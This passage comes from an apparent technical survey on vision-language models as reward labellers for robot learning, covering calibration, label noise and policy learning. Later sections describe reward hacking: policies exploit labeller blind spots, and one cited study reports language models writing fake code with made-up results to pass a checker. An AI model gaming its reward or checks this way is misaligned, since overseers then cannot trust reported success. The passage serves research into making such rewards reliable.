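Ranking is a separate property, usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, it is the chance that the labeller gives a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.50 is no better than chance, and 1.00 means that every success scores above every failure. The labeller in the table has an AUROC of 0.74.

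Replacing the labeller's three probabilities with 0.20, 0.40 and 0.70 lowers the ECE to zero but leaves the AUROC at 0.74, because the order of the attempts doesn't change. A labeller that reported 0.39 for every attempt would also have an ECE of zero, since 39 of the 100 attempts succeeded, but its AUROC would be 0.50 and a policy could learn nothing from it.

Ranking attempts correctly is enough for a system that picks the best ones from a batch. Calibration matters when the system stops an attempt once its predicted probability of success reaches a threshold, such as 0.95, or uses that probability directly as the reward. If the probabilities are calibrated, the average reward equals the true success rate, so raising one raises the other. This holds only while the labeller stays calibrated as the policy's behaviour changes.

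### Confidence in words

The easiest way to get a probability from a model is to ask for one. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested this on two small open models identifying food in photographs. One of them, Qwen2-VL, stated an average confidence between 0.87 and 0.90 in each of the 19 image conditions. In very dark, noisy photographs, its accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, while its stated confidence stayed at 0.87.

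The probabilities that the model assigned to the words of its answer were more useful than its stated confidence. With strong glare, about 13 of 100 answers were wrong. In that condition, AUROC, which measures how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.91 for the word probabilities and 0.69 for the stated confidence. Neither signal worked well in the darkest photographs. Some of the study's most striking figures deserve little weight because the model made only one or two mistakes in several conditions. ECE was low for both signals on clear photographs because nearly every answer was right and both signals were high.

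Stated confidence may also depend little on the reasoning that precedes it. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied parts of Qwen3-VL-8B's written reasoning and measured how much the model's stated confidence changed. In 64% to 73% of cases, the model's confidence in what it had seen barely moved. After training meant to improve calibration, that share rose to 70–79%.

### Agreement among repeated answers

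Another option is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the answers, and count how many agree. If eight of ten answers are "success", the confidence is 0.8. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) compared this with other measures on four sets of questions about images. Agreement remained a good guide to which answers were right when the models reasoned first, and often became a better one. But it takes ten queries per attempt instead of one.

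Agreement between repeated runs can also be misleading. *VISOR* (Saurabh, Valle and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge 1,032 videos of simulated robot arms and also rate how well the robot had done each task, and repeated the test ten times. On three of the four tasks, Gemini got the same share of ratings right in every run, but that share was only 22% to 30%. The randomness setting was zero, so repeated runs would agree whether or not the answers were good. Even with more randomness, ten answers about the same video can share a mistake, for example if the camera angle makes an empty gripper look full.

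### Token probabilities

A VLM generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. The probability of "success" where the verdict belongs can serve as a confidence score, with no extra computation. Many proprietary services don't provide these probabilities, but Saurabh and colleagues could obtain them for both of their models.

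Half of the videos for each task in VISOR show successes, so the reported precision and recall are enough to work out approximate accuracies. The table compares them with the average probability that each model gave to its own verdict:

| Task | GPT-4.1: accuracy | GPT-4.1: confidence | Gemini 2.5 Flash: accuracy | Gemini 2.5 Flash: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move one object near another | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
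| Pick up an object | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Put an object in a container | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Put an object on another | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so Gemini's was at least 0.42 on the first task. Its confidence also barely varied, so it gives little basis for ranking the model's answers. Saurabh and colleagues measured the correlation between each model's uncertainty and the severity of its errors. The highest correlation was 0.31, and most were below 0.10 for Gemini and below 0.22 for GPT-4.1. All the videos are simulated, and both models date from 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

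Welch and colleagues found that written reasoning usually raised a model's accuracy but made its token probabilities a poorer guide to which answers were right. They suggest that the reasoning already implies a verdict by the time the model states it, so the final token is easy to predict whether or not the verdict is correct. In one of their examples, a model measured something as 3 inches instead of 2, and its confidence in the wrong answer rose as the reasoning went on. A labeller that reasons first may therefore give better verdicts with less informative probabilities. Written reasoning can't explain GPT-4.1's overconfidence in VISOR, though, because the prompt there asked for the verdict alone.

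### Using "True" as a reward

Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, turn a token probability into a reward without any written answer. The VLM receives the video so far and a statement that the robot completes the task, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the next token is "True":

r_t = log p( "True" | video up to step t, instruction )

If the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.20, the reward rises from −3.9 to −1.6. Repeating the query for longer and longer parts of the video gives a progress curve.

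On successful demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment, the rank correlation between these rewards and frame order was 0.87 for Qwen3-VL-8B. It was only 0.22 when the same model wrote percentages for shuffled frames, as in Generative Value Learning. The model's token probabilities evidently contain information about progress that is missing from the percentages it writes. Chen and colleagues also built a success score from such probabilities and tested it on 150 successful and 129 failed attempts. Its AUROC was 0.94 with the 8B model and 0.965 with the 32B model, compared with 0.93 for Robometer, a trained reward model.

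These are all measures of ranking, but the probabilities themselves are far from calibrated. For 150 successful attempts with the right instruction, the average reward was −1.68, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.19 that the next token is "True". With the wrong instruction it was −5.04, or less than 0.01. The difference is large and useful, but 0.19 is not the chance that those attempts succeeded. One reason it is so low is that the model divides probability among all the tokens in its vocabulary, including other ways to say yes. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, makes a similar distinction when it describes scores from general models as a semantic prior instead of a calibrated progress reward.

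The method is also sensitive to formatting. Adding the standard markers of a chat conversation around the same prompt cut Qwen3-VL-8B's order correlation from 0.945 to 0.50 on the researchers' own robot videos.

### A calibrated readout in a new laboratory

Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, goes a step further and calibrates the token probabilities. (This is Josef Chen, who was not involved in TOPReward.) RoboJev is a 27B VLM with additional training on 52,598 robot episodes. It receives the instruction, ten frames and sometimes a final frame from other cameras. It then compares only the tokens "true" and "false". If z₁ and z₀ are the model's raw scores for those tokens, the probability of success is, apart from two tiny correction terms,

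p = exp(z₁ / T) / ( exp(z₀ / T) + exp(z₁ / T) )

Fitting T, the temperature, on separate labelled episodes brings the probabilities closer to the observed success rates. Chen's value is 0.9, which raises the probability from 0.88 to 0.90 when z₁ is 2 points higher than z₀. A temperature makes all the probabilities more or less extreme but never changes their order, so it can improve ECE without affecting AUROC.

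| Test | Attempts | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SO-101, a robot arm familiar from training | 268 | 0.993 | 0.032 |
| Public videos with a clear outcome | 135 | 0.984 | 0.027 |
| Eight unseen combinations of laboratory, robot and scene | 459 | 0.890 | 0.148 |

On the familiar robot, the probabilities were off by about 3 percentage points on average. In the unseen settings, they were off by about 15 points and were often too low. A system that rewarded only attempts scored above 0.5 would therefore miss some successes there. Balanced accuracy at that threshold fell from 95% to 78%.

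The first two results somewhat overstate the model's performance. The SO-101 tests took place in the same physical environment as some of the training episodes, although two of the eight tasks were new. Chen left out 65 of the original 200 public videos because the person labelling them could not tell whether the robot had succeeded. Chen also looked at the test sets while developing the model.

The videos from the unseen settings seem to be harder in general, so unfamiliarity probably doesn't account for all of the drop. GPT-6 Astra, a general OpenAI model that received only four frames, also fell from an AUROC of 0.987 on the familiar robot to 0.862 in the unseen settings. The model that RoboJev started from scored slightly higher there than RoboJev (0.900 against 0.890), but the difference could be chance. The additional training clearly helped on the familiar robot, where ECE had been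 0.114 before it, but brought no visible benefit elsewhere.

The GPT-6 result also complicates the case against stated confidence. Astra and the three other frontier models in the comparison wrote down probabilities, which had AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99 on the familiar robot and 0.86 to 0.87 in the unseen settings. Strong models released in 2026 can evidently state probabilities that rank attempts well, unlike the small model in Ferdous's study, but good ranking doesn't establish that the probabilities are calibrated. Chen did not test paraphrases either, so RoboJev's calibration result covers only one phrasing of each instruction.

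### Calibration for a score from 1 to 5

A progress score is not a probability, so calibration needs a slightly different definition. The simplest version requires that attempts with a score of 4 deserve a 4 on average, and likewise for every other score:

E[ r | r̂ = s ] = s

Here r is the true score and r̂ is the labeller's score. The cautious labeller described earlier, which gave a 4 to an attempt that deserved a 5, fails this test even though it never scored a worse attempt above a better one. The error may do little harm if the system only compares attempts, but it is serious if only a 5 earns a reward. As with probabilities, a labeller that gave every attempt the average score would pass the test but be useless for telling good attempts from bad ones.

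A stricter version of calibration uses the probability of each score. Suppose a labeller gives one attempt probabilities of 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.60 for the scores 1 to 5. It gives another attempt 0.40 for a 1 and 0.60 for a 5, perhaps because it can't detect whether the gripper is holding the drawer handle. The most likely score is 5 in both cases, but the expected scores are 4.25 and 3.4. Calibration in this sense means that 60% of the attempts given a 0.60 probability of a 5 deserve a 5, and that the same holds for the other scores.

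Using the expected score as the reward keeps this difference, which is lost if the labeller just writes "5". *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes LLM-as-a-Verifier, which averages expected scores over repeated queries and uses the result for reward shaping. Expected scores help only if the probabilities are informative. If they were as extreme as Gemini's in VISOR, both attempts would get an expected score of almost exactly 5.

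### The same labeller at different success rates

Even a labeller whose error rates never change can become badly calibrated as the policy improves. Take one that recognises 90% of successes and 64% of failures. Its balanced accuracy is 0.77, the same as the best detector's in FailBench. If π is the share of attempts that succeed, the share of its "success" verdicts that are right is

0.90π / ( 0.90π + 0.36(1 − π) )

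because it also accepts 36% of the failures. For 1,000 attempts, this gives:

| Attempts that succeed | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | "Success" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 342 | 12% |
| 20% | 180 | 288 | 38% |
| 50% | 450 | 180 | 71% |
| 90% | 810 | 36 | 96% |

On a test set with equal numbers of successes and failures, the calibrated confidence for a "success" label from this labeller is 0.71. If a researcher calibrated the labeller on that set and then used it on a beginner policy that succeeds in 5% of its attempts, it would still assign 0.71 to each "success" label, when the correct figure is 0.12. A threshold of 0.5 would accept all of these labels. Once the policy succeeds in 90% of its attempts, 0.71 is too low.

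A user can correct for this if the success rate is known. A "success" verdict multiplies the odds of success by 0.90 / 0.36 = 2.5, so odds of 1 to 19 become 2.5 to 19, a probability of 12%. But during training, the success rate is usually what the labeller is supposed to measure, so someone has to estimate it by checking a sample of attempts by hand.

The error rates may also change during training. As a policy improves, more of its remaining failures are near misses. Saurabh and colleagues found that their models often accepted attempts in which the arm almost placed the object on its target. A labeller that catches 64% of failures early in training could therefore catch a smaller share later.

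## How wrong labels change what a policy learns

If a labeller accepts 90% of successes and 36% of failures, most of the rewards it gives a beginner policy are for failures, because the policy rarely succeeds. The policy can still learn from these rewards, because a success is more likely than a failure to earn one. How well it learns depends on whether the labeller's errors are spread evenly across everything the policy does.

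### When errors are random

Let T be the share of successes that the labeller accepts, F the share of failures that it accepts, and p the policy's true success rate. An accepted attempt earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0. Successes then earn T on average and failures earn F, so the policy's average reward is

pT + (1 − p)F = F + (T − F)p

With T = 0.90 and F = 0.36, this is 0.36 + 0.54p, so policies that succeed in 5%, 50% and 90% of attempts average 0.387, 0.63 and 0.846. As long as T is larger than F, a policy that succeeds more often has a higher average, and the policy with the highest average is the best one. The constant term F doesn't change the ranking because it adds the same amount to every policy's average.

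What suffers is the size of the differences. An improvement of 10 percentage points in true success raises the average reward by only 0.054 instead of 0.10. The factor T − F follows directly from balanced accuracy, which is (T + 1 − F)/2:

T − F = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

A balanced accuracy of 0.77 therefore leaves 54% of the signal, while guessing leaves none. The best score on contact-rich assembly in FailBench's main comparison was 0.60, which would leave 20%.

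### The cost in rollouts

A smaller signal takes more rollouts to detect. Suppose a researcher wants to tell a policy that succeeds 10% of the time from one that succeeds 20% of the time, and wants the expected difference to be twice its standard error. If q₁ and q₂ are the two average rewards, the number of rollouts per policy is

n = 4 [ q₁(1 − q₁) + q₂(1 − q₂) ] / (q₁ − q₂)²

Comparing the weaker policies takes 100 rollouts per policy with perfect labels and about 675 with this labeller. Telling a 50% success rate from a 60% one takes about 200 with perfect labels and 615 with the labeller. The same labeller adds more rollouts for the weaker policies because they produce more failures for it to accept by mistake. With T = 0.60 and F = 0.40, comparing the weaker policies would take about 4,900 rollouts per policy.

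Knowing the error rates doesn't solve this problem. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) describes how to rebuild a reward with the correct average when the error rates are known. In this example, a "success" label would become 1.19 and a "failure" label −0.67, so real successes would average 1 and real failures 0. But the correction only stretches the scale, so the noise grows along with the signal.

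A learning algorithm has the same difficulty as the researcher, since it also has to work out which behaviour earns more. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed this for GRPO, a policy-gradient method common in training language models. GRPO takes a group of attempts at the same task, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. After this step, the expected gap between a success and a failure is

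(T − F) / √( q(1 − q) )

where q is the average reward. When T is larger than F, training moves the policy towards success. When they are equal, the policy drifts, and when F is larger, it gets worse. For a policy that succeeds half the time, the labeller with T = 0.90 and F = 0.36 reduces the gap from 2.0 to 1.1. At a success rate of 5%, it reduces the gap from 4.6 to 1.1. Random errors therefore slow a beginner most.

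Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a small language model to write Python programs. They ran unit tests on each program and then flipped some of the results at random. The model solved 12.8% of validation problems on the first try before training. These are averages over five runs of 1,410 steps:

| Successes accepted (T) | Failures accepted (F) | T − F | Solved after training |
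|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The two middle rows have the same T − F, but false positives did slightly more damage than false negatives. Rad and colleagues link this to the speed of learning late in training, although their analysis gives the labeller without false negatives the advantage at that stage. The difference more likely comes from the start of training, when about 13 out of 100 programs are correct. The labeller whose only error is rejecting successes accepts 4 programs, all correct. The labeller whose only error is accepting failures accepts 74, of which 13 are correct. By the formula above, the gap is 1.6 for the first labeller and 0.7 for the second. By the same calculation, false negatives do more damage when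 the policy succeeds most of the time.

Random errors in theory only delay the same final result, but training stops when the time or money runs out, so a delay can mean a worse policy. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards for language models and found that random errors mostly slow learning, with exceptions. In one study, a Qwen model trained with the rewards for 40% of the questions flipped reached 72% on a maths test, compared with 76% without errors. A Llama model collapsed when only 30% were flipped, although T − F was still 0.4. Random errors can also lower the final result permanently if the algorithm penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point, because a weaker reward does less to overcome the penalty.

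### Where the simple result breaks down

The derivation assumes that errors do not depend on how the policy behaves, so T and F must be the same for every policy and every way of succeeding or failing. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call errors that meet this assumption random, and errors that depend on the content of the attempt systematic.

Systematic errors can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose policy A succeeds in 50% of attempts and drops the object in the rest, while policy B succeeds in 40% and leaves the object hovering just above its target in the rest. The labeller accepts 90% of successes, 10% of drops and 60% of hovers. A's average reward is 0.50 and B's is 0.72, so training on these labels favours the worse policy. A test that pooled equal numbers of attempts from both policies would not reveal this, because it would put F, the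 share of failures accepted, at about 0.37 and T − F, its gap from the share of successes accepted, at 0.53.

VLM errors on robot videos are probably more like this second case, since the labellers miss some kinds of failure far more often than others. But systematic errors don't always ruin training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined training with weak tests that accepted some incorrect computer programs but still separated right from wrong on average. The models did not learn to produce more of the incorrect programs that passed, whose share stayed flat in two model families and fell in the third.

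Systematic false negatives can also be fairly harmless if the policy has another way to succeed. Egashira and colleagues trained models to add and subtract decimals with a checker that rejected correct answers in a certain format. The models stopped using that format and eventually did about as well as models trained with a perfect checker. A robot might similarly learn to move its arm aside if the labeller rejects successes that the arm hides from the camera. False positives are more dangerous when a policy can learn to produce them, because training then reinforces the mislabelled behaviour instead of discouraging it.

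The result also requires that each attempt get only one label. Suppose the system asks the labeller after every step whether the drawer is open, and the attempt ends when it really is. A robot that never opens the drawer collects 0.36 per step on average, or about 25 over 70 steps. One that opens it at step 20 collects 19 × 0.36 + 0.90, or about 7.7. The errors are still random, but the policy earns more reward by never opening the drawer. Discounting reduces the difference without removing it.

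With two possible labels, random errors preserve the ranking of policies as long as T exceeds F, but with more than two they can change which policy is best, as *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) points out. Suppose one policy always pulls the drawer halfway and deserves a 3. Another opens it fully in 45% of attempts, for a 5, and achieves nothing in the rest, for a 1, so its true average is 2.8. If the labeller gives half-open drawers a 2 and gets everything else right, the averages become 2.0 and 2.8, and the order reverses. This happens even though the labeller never scores a worse attempt above a better one, because it narrows the gap between a 1 and a 3. To preserve the ranking of policies in general, the average label has to rise in a straight line with the true score.

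### Whether false positives do more harm

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that false positives hurt learning more than false negatives. Its agents play games with a written walkthrough, which contains instructions such as "climb down the middle ladder" and "jump over the skull". The game itself rewards the agent only when it reaches a goal, and a VLM adds rewards along the way for behaviour that matches the current instruction.

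Huang and colleagues treat the extra reward as an estimate, h(s), of V*(s), the reward the agent can still earn from state s under the best policy. If the VLM rewards the agent for an instruction it has not carried out, h(s) is too high, because the agent will have to go back and do that part. They use an existing upper limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one. One part adds up the underestimates along the best policy's path, and the other adds up the overestimates along the path of the policy being trained. The first part stays bounded, but overestimates draw the policy towards states where h(s) is too high, which adds more overestimates to the second part.

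This is a plausible account of how false positives accumulate, but it compares worst-case limits and doesn't prove that a false positive always does more harm than a missed success. It also assumes that the agent has another source of reward. If the VLM misses every success in one of these games, the agent can still learn from the game's own reward, but a robot whose only reward comes from the VLM would have nothing to learn from.

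#### Comparing the two errors

To compare false negatives and false positives directly, Huang and colleagues built artificial reward models that read the game's internal state. One left out the reward for a percentage of the subgoals. The other rewarded every subgoal but also gave a small one-off reward of 0.1 at locations covering the same percentage of the map. Agents trained with the false positives did worse. But the amounts of error are hard to compare, because 10% of the map may contain far more places than 10% of the subgoals.

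In a second experiment, which allows a more useful comparison, agents had to get through three rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari platform game where rewards are rare. All the agents below also received a novelty bonus, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. The middle column shows the area under the reward curve, which is larger when an agent learns faster.

| Instruction rewards | Learning speed | Runs that reached the goal |
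|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 100% |
| Correct | 0.61 | 100% |
| Small rewards for coming near each target | 0.18 | 73% |
| Rewards for instructions in any order | 0.05 | 17% |

Huang and colleagues treat the first row as a labeller that misses every success, which would mean that missing every success was much better than rewarding near misses. In the last row, agents kept returning to the door mentioned in the final instruction without having fetched the key. The comparison depends heavily on the novelty bonus. Without it, agents with no instruction rewards never reached the goal, while those with correct ones always did. The experiment shows that bad extra rewards can ruin a method that already works, but it doesn't establish that missing every success is acceptable when there is no other reward to learn from.

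#### Real similarity rewards and BIMI

The main experiments used actual VLMs in three environments: *Montezuma's Revenge*, a survival game called Crafter, and a Minigrid task in which the agent has to touch objects in the right order. The VLMs were similarity models based on CLIP, with extra training on each game. They do not reason in text, so the results are weak evidence of how often a reasoning VLM would make the same mistakes. The evidence about what false positives do to a policy applies better to reasoning VLMs, because the artificial reward models did not involve a VLM.

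Similarity models have two weaknesses that produce false positives. They can give similar scores to instructions with similar words but different results, such as taking the red pill and taking the blue one. They are also insensitive to whether steps are complete and in the right order. When Huang and colleagues reversed a recording, negated its instruction or cut off half of a two-part task, the scores stayed high. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents received rewards even for falling off cliffs.

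Their remedy, BIMI (short for "binary mutual information"), makes rewards rarer:

r = max( 1[score ≥ q̂] − p(l), 0 )

The first term is 1 if the similarity score reaches a threshold q̂, and 0 otherwise. Huang and colleagues set the threshold from examples of correct matches, aiming to accept at least 90% of them. Each instruction earns a reward only once, whereas the earlier methods kept giving rewards at every step up to a cap. The second term, p(l), is the fraction of steps in which the model classified instruction l as being fulfilled by the previous policy. If it classified "climb the ladder" as fulfilled in 30% of steps, the reward for that instruction falls from 1 to 0.7, because a signal that appears that often is probably unreliable.

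The table gives results for one of the two similarity models, Pixl2R, which scores only the latest frame. The table's scores combine subtask success rates. Higher is better, but scores are not comparable between games.

| Extra reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
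| Similarity and novelty bonus | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| BIMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| BIMI and novelty bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

Agents trained with similarity rewards did worse than agents given no extra reward in all three games. In Minigrid, adding similarity rewards to the novelty bonus more than cancelled the bonus's benefit, so agents scored lower than they did with neither. BIMI recovered much of the lost performance, but BIMI with the novelty bonus clearly beat the bonus alone only in *Montezuma's Revenge*. In Crafter, BIMI lowered the score further, probably because agents have to repeat actions like drinking water and the frequency term penalises repetition.

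Crafter also shows that a good test score doesn't guarantee that agents will learn well. The agents did badly there even though Pixl2R's precision on held-out examples was 0.98, meaning that only 2% of the matches it accepted were wrong. This was partly because the walkthrough did not cover events such as a zombie attack. But the test examples also came from expert play, so they left out many things that a half-trained agent does.

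### What happened when robots learned from the labels

The *RoboReward* experiments come closer to the question of VLM judges, because their labellers score whole attempts. Lee and colleagues began in simulation with three robot-arm tasks from Robomimic, a standard benchmark. They used DSRL, an algorithm that starts from a diffusion policy already trained on demonstrations. The policy turns random noise into actions, and DSRL learns which noise leads to good actions.

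The first experiment compared types of reward by training a Qwen2.5-VL model to predict each type from video. Policies learned almost as fast from predicted progress scores, whether continuous or on a five-level scale, as from the simulator's true success signal. They learned much more slowly from predicted yes-or-no verdicts on success. The true signal was also yes-or-no, so the format alone doesn't explain the slower learning. Perhaps graded scores limit the damage from a mistake, since giving an attempt a 5 instead of a 4 is an error of a quarter of the scale, while a wrong verdict is an error of the whole scale.

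Lee and colleagues then trained policies using labels from the original Qwen2.5-VL and from versions of the five-level model at different stages of its training, until the policies stopped improving. More accurate labellers produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy (measured by mean absolute error) and policy performance. Differences in accuracy therefore account for roughly 69% (0.83²) of the variation in performance.

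That is good evidence that accuracy matters, but it comes from favourable conditions. All the labellers were versions of one model, so they probably made similar kinds of error in different amounts, and average error is a good summary in that case. Two unrelated models with the same average error could teach a policy very different things if one of them labels as a success a failure that the policy often produces.

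The real-robot experiments used a WidowX arm and two tasks, moving a toy monkey onto a towel and opening a drawer. One policy learned from a person's judgments, one from RoboReward 8B's and one from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5's. Each policy trained for 6,000 steps, or at least 85 attempts of up to 70 steps each, and then had 20 trials per task. The ranges are 95% Wilson confidence intervals calculated from the published success rates.

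| Source of the reward | Toy monkey | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% (1–24%) | 10% (3–30%) |
| Person | 75% (53–89%) | 90% (70–97%) |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% (30–70%) | 80% (58–92%) |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% (3–30%) | 45% (26–66%) |

Labels from a VLM can improve a real robot's policy. The policies trained with RoboReward's rewards did far better than the starting policy on both tasks, and the one trained with Gemini's probably did so on the drawer task. With so few trials, the advantage of human rewards over RoboReward's could be chance, even the 25-point difference on the monkey task. The evidence that RoboReward's rewards work better than Gemini's is fairly convincing for the monkey task and borderline for the drawer. The ranges account only for chance in the final trials. Lee and colleagues report one result per task and reward, so it isn't clear how much the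 results would change if training were repeated.

The two models come out in the same order here as on RoboRewardBench, where RoboReward 8B had the smaller average error. But two models are too few to confirm a relationship between that error and the results. The comparison with the human labeller is also imperfect because the person gave scores of 0 or 1 and the models gave scores from 1 to 5, so the labels differed in format as well as accuracy.

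Random errors alone might stop a policy from learning in a run this short. If the policy succeeds in 5% of 85 attempts, it produces about four successes. A labeller with T = 0.90 and F = 0.36 would accept nearly all of them, along with about 29 failures. The policy would have to learn what the four successes have in common before the run ended. Gemini's error rates on the training attempts are unknown, and its errors were probably not random. For example, if a policy can earn a 5 with the monkey still hanging above the towel, training would do little to teach it to let go.

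### When the data are fixed

Random labelling errors can do more harm in offline learning than in online learning. An online policy that repeats a behaviour gets a new label each time, so the errors average out. In a fixed dataset, a behaviour that appears once has only one label, so there are no others to offset an error.

A simplified version of IQL, the algorithm from the RG-VLM experiments, roughly illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose 5% of the attempts in a dataset succeed, each attempt counts as a single choice, and the network memorises every label. With β = 3, the policy copies an attempt labelled 1 about 20 times as strongly as one labelled 0. Successes make up 51% of what the policy imitates if the labels are perfect, but only 11% if T = 0.90 and F = 0.36. If the network instead averages the labels of similar attempts, the share rises from 11% to 21%, so random errors do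 less harm in a dataset with many examples of each behaviour.

The offline policy learns only from the first round, whereas an online policy could then collect new attempts with an 11% success rate, have them labelled and learn again. After four such rounds, its success rate would reach about 60%.

Whether wrong labels matter in offline reinforcement learning depends heavily on the data. Offline algorithms stay close to the recorded behaviour, so data from competent behaviour can produce a good policy even with meaningless rewards.

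Li and colleagues give an example in which even the recorded behaviour is flawed. An agent in a small grid should reach a key and avoid lava. The recordings end early if the agent touches lava, while an agent that reaches the key can stay there indefinitely. The algorithm treats short recordings as the worst outcome, so it learns to reach the key whether the rewards are all zero, random or the negative of the true ones. Plain imitation of the same data fails. The labels contain no information about the task, so that information comes from how the data was collected.

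Robot datasets may not have this helpful pattern. If successful attempts stop as soon as the task is done and failures run until the time limit, long recordings are a sign of failure. Li and colleagues warn that even correct rewards may not produce the behaviour the user wants if the data is biased against it.

They also found that more varied data can make offline learning more sensitive to wrong rewards. Varied data can contain better behaviour than a narrow set of demonstrations, but it also contains more bad behaviour, and the algorithm can distinguish the two only by their labels. Learning from successful demonstrations, like RG-VLM's, therefore requires little accuracy from the labeller, while learning from the failures, near misses and occasional successes of half-trained policies depends almost completely on it.

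## What happens when the policy exploits the labeller's errors

So far, the example labeller has accepted 90% of successes and 36% of failures, whatever the robot did wrong. Suppose instead that it accepts one kind of failure 95% of the time, perhaps because the gripper stops in front of the closed drawer and hides it from the camera. A policy that fails this way on every attempt never opens the drawer but earns 0.95 on average, while a perfect policy earns 0.90. An algorithm that maximises the label will favour the failing policy if it finds it.

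A test on recorded rollouts can miss this problem. If the hidden-drawer trick makes up 4 in every 1,000 failures in the test set, it raises the share of failures accepted from 36.0% to 36.2%, and balanced accuracy falls from 0.770 to 0.769. But during training, the policy produces more of whatever earns reward. Once half of its failures use the trick, the labeller accepts 66% of its failures. When they all do, the labeller accepts 95%, and its balanced accuracy is 0.475, slightly worse than guessing. Accuracy falls even though the labeller hasn't changed, because a kind of failure that was rare in the test set has become common.

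Egashira and colleagues deliberately produced this shift in arithmetic experiments with language models. One checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. By about step 50 of training, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the model gave, and the model stopped improving because almost all its attempts earned the same reward. A second checker accepted near misses on only one side of the correct value. It made fewer mistakes at the start, but training went worse with it than with the first.

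The effect also depends on what the policy has to do to trigger the error. Gupta and Joshi report that a checker that accepted any answer containing "python" reduced accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a correct checker, because the model learned to write fake code with made-up results. When the trigger was "Certainly", accuracy still reached 64.3%, because a model can say "Certainly" and still do the sum correctly.

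Some errors never get exploited. Egashira and colleagues found that triggers that were initially rare and usually came with wrong answers became rarer during training. An error may spread more easily if it works on many tasks. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), hacking increased when the same false positives worked across more prompts, and giving each prompt its own copy of the model removed the effect. A robot policy that learns many tasks at once might similarly carry a trick from one task to another.

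### Low average error, high regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025), which Luo and colleagues cite, shows theoretically that a learned reward can have low prediction error and still lead to high regret. Regret is the true reward of the best possible policy minus that of the policy that training produces.

A simplified version of the argument shows what the result depends on. Suppose there are finitely many behaviours, true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each behaviour b makes up a share D(b) of the test data. The average error of the learned reward r̂ is

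ε = Σ D(b) × | r̂(b) − r(b) |

If every behaviour makes up at least a share d of the data, no single error can be larger than ε/d. The policy that maximises r̂ can look better than the best policy only if r̂ overrates the first, underrates the second, or both, so

regret ≤ 2ε / d

A small enough error therefore guarantees low regret, but only if the data cover everything the policy could do. If a behaviour makes up 0.4% of the data, ε has to be at most 0.0002 to guarantee a regret of at most 0.1. If r̂ is perfect except that it gives this behaviour a 1 instead of a 0, the average error is 0.004, but a policy that always does this scores as high as a perfect one. If r̂ also underrates real successes very slightly, the useless policy scores higher and the regret is 1, the largest possible. For robot videos, d is effectively zero, because no dataset contains every way to fail.

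Other formulas link accuracy to regret more directly, but they need stronger assumptions. The derivation in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), for example, treats the error as normally distributed noise added to the true reward, which excludes errors that the policy can seek out.

Accuracy on recorded data still helps predict whether a labeller will improve a policy. In one study that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, language-model judges that were at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than it started, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

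### Two drawers in CriticHack

*CriticHack* shows how such an error can spread while the robot gets better at its task. Luo and colleagues started with a policy that had learned from demonstrations to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The upper drawer was already partly open. The policy made 5,040 practice attempts in each training run.

The experiments used two reward models. Robometer received eight frames and returned a probability of success, and RoboReward 8B returned its expected score on the 1-to-5 scale. Some runs instead used Robometer's published training recipe, which rewards progress at each step and ends an attempt once the probability of success passes 0.6.

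Luo and colleagues measured true outcomes from the simulator's record of joint positions and contacts, which the reward models did not receive. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the upper drawer opened more than 20 mm further. In control runs, the policy learned from the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. Over 512 test attempts, the starting policy succeeded in 17% and opened the wrong drawer in 14%. The table gives the changes after training, in percentage points with approximate 95% intervals.

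| Source of the reward | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 ± 3.4 | +10.9 ± 3.6 |
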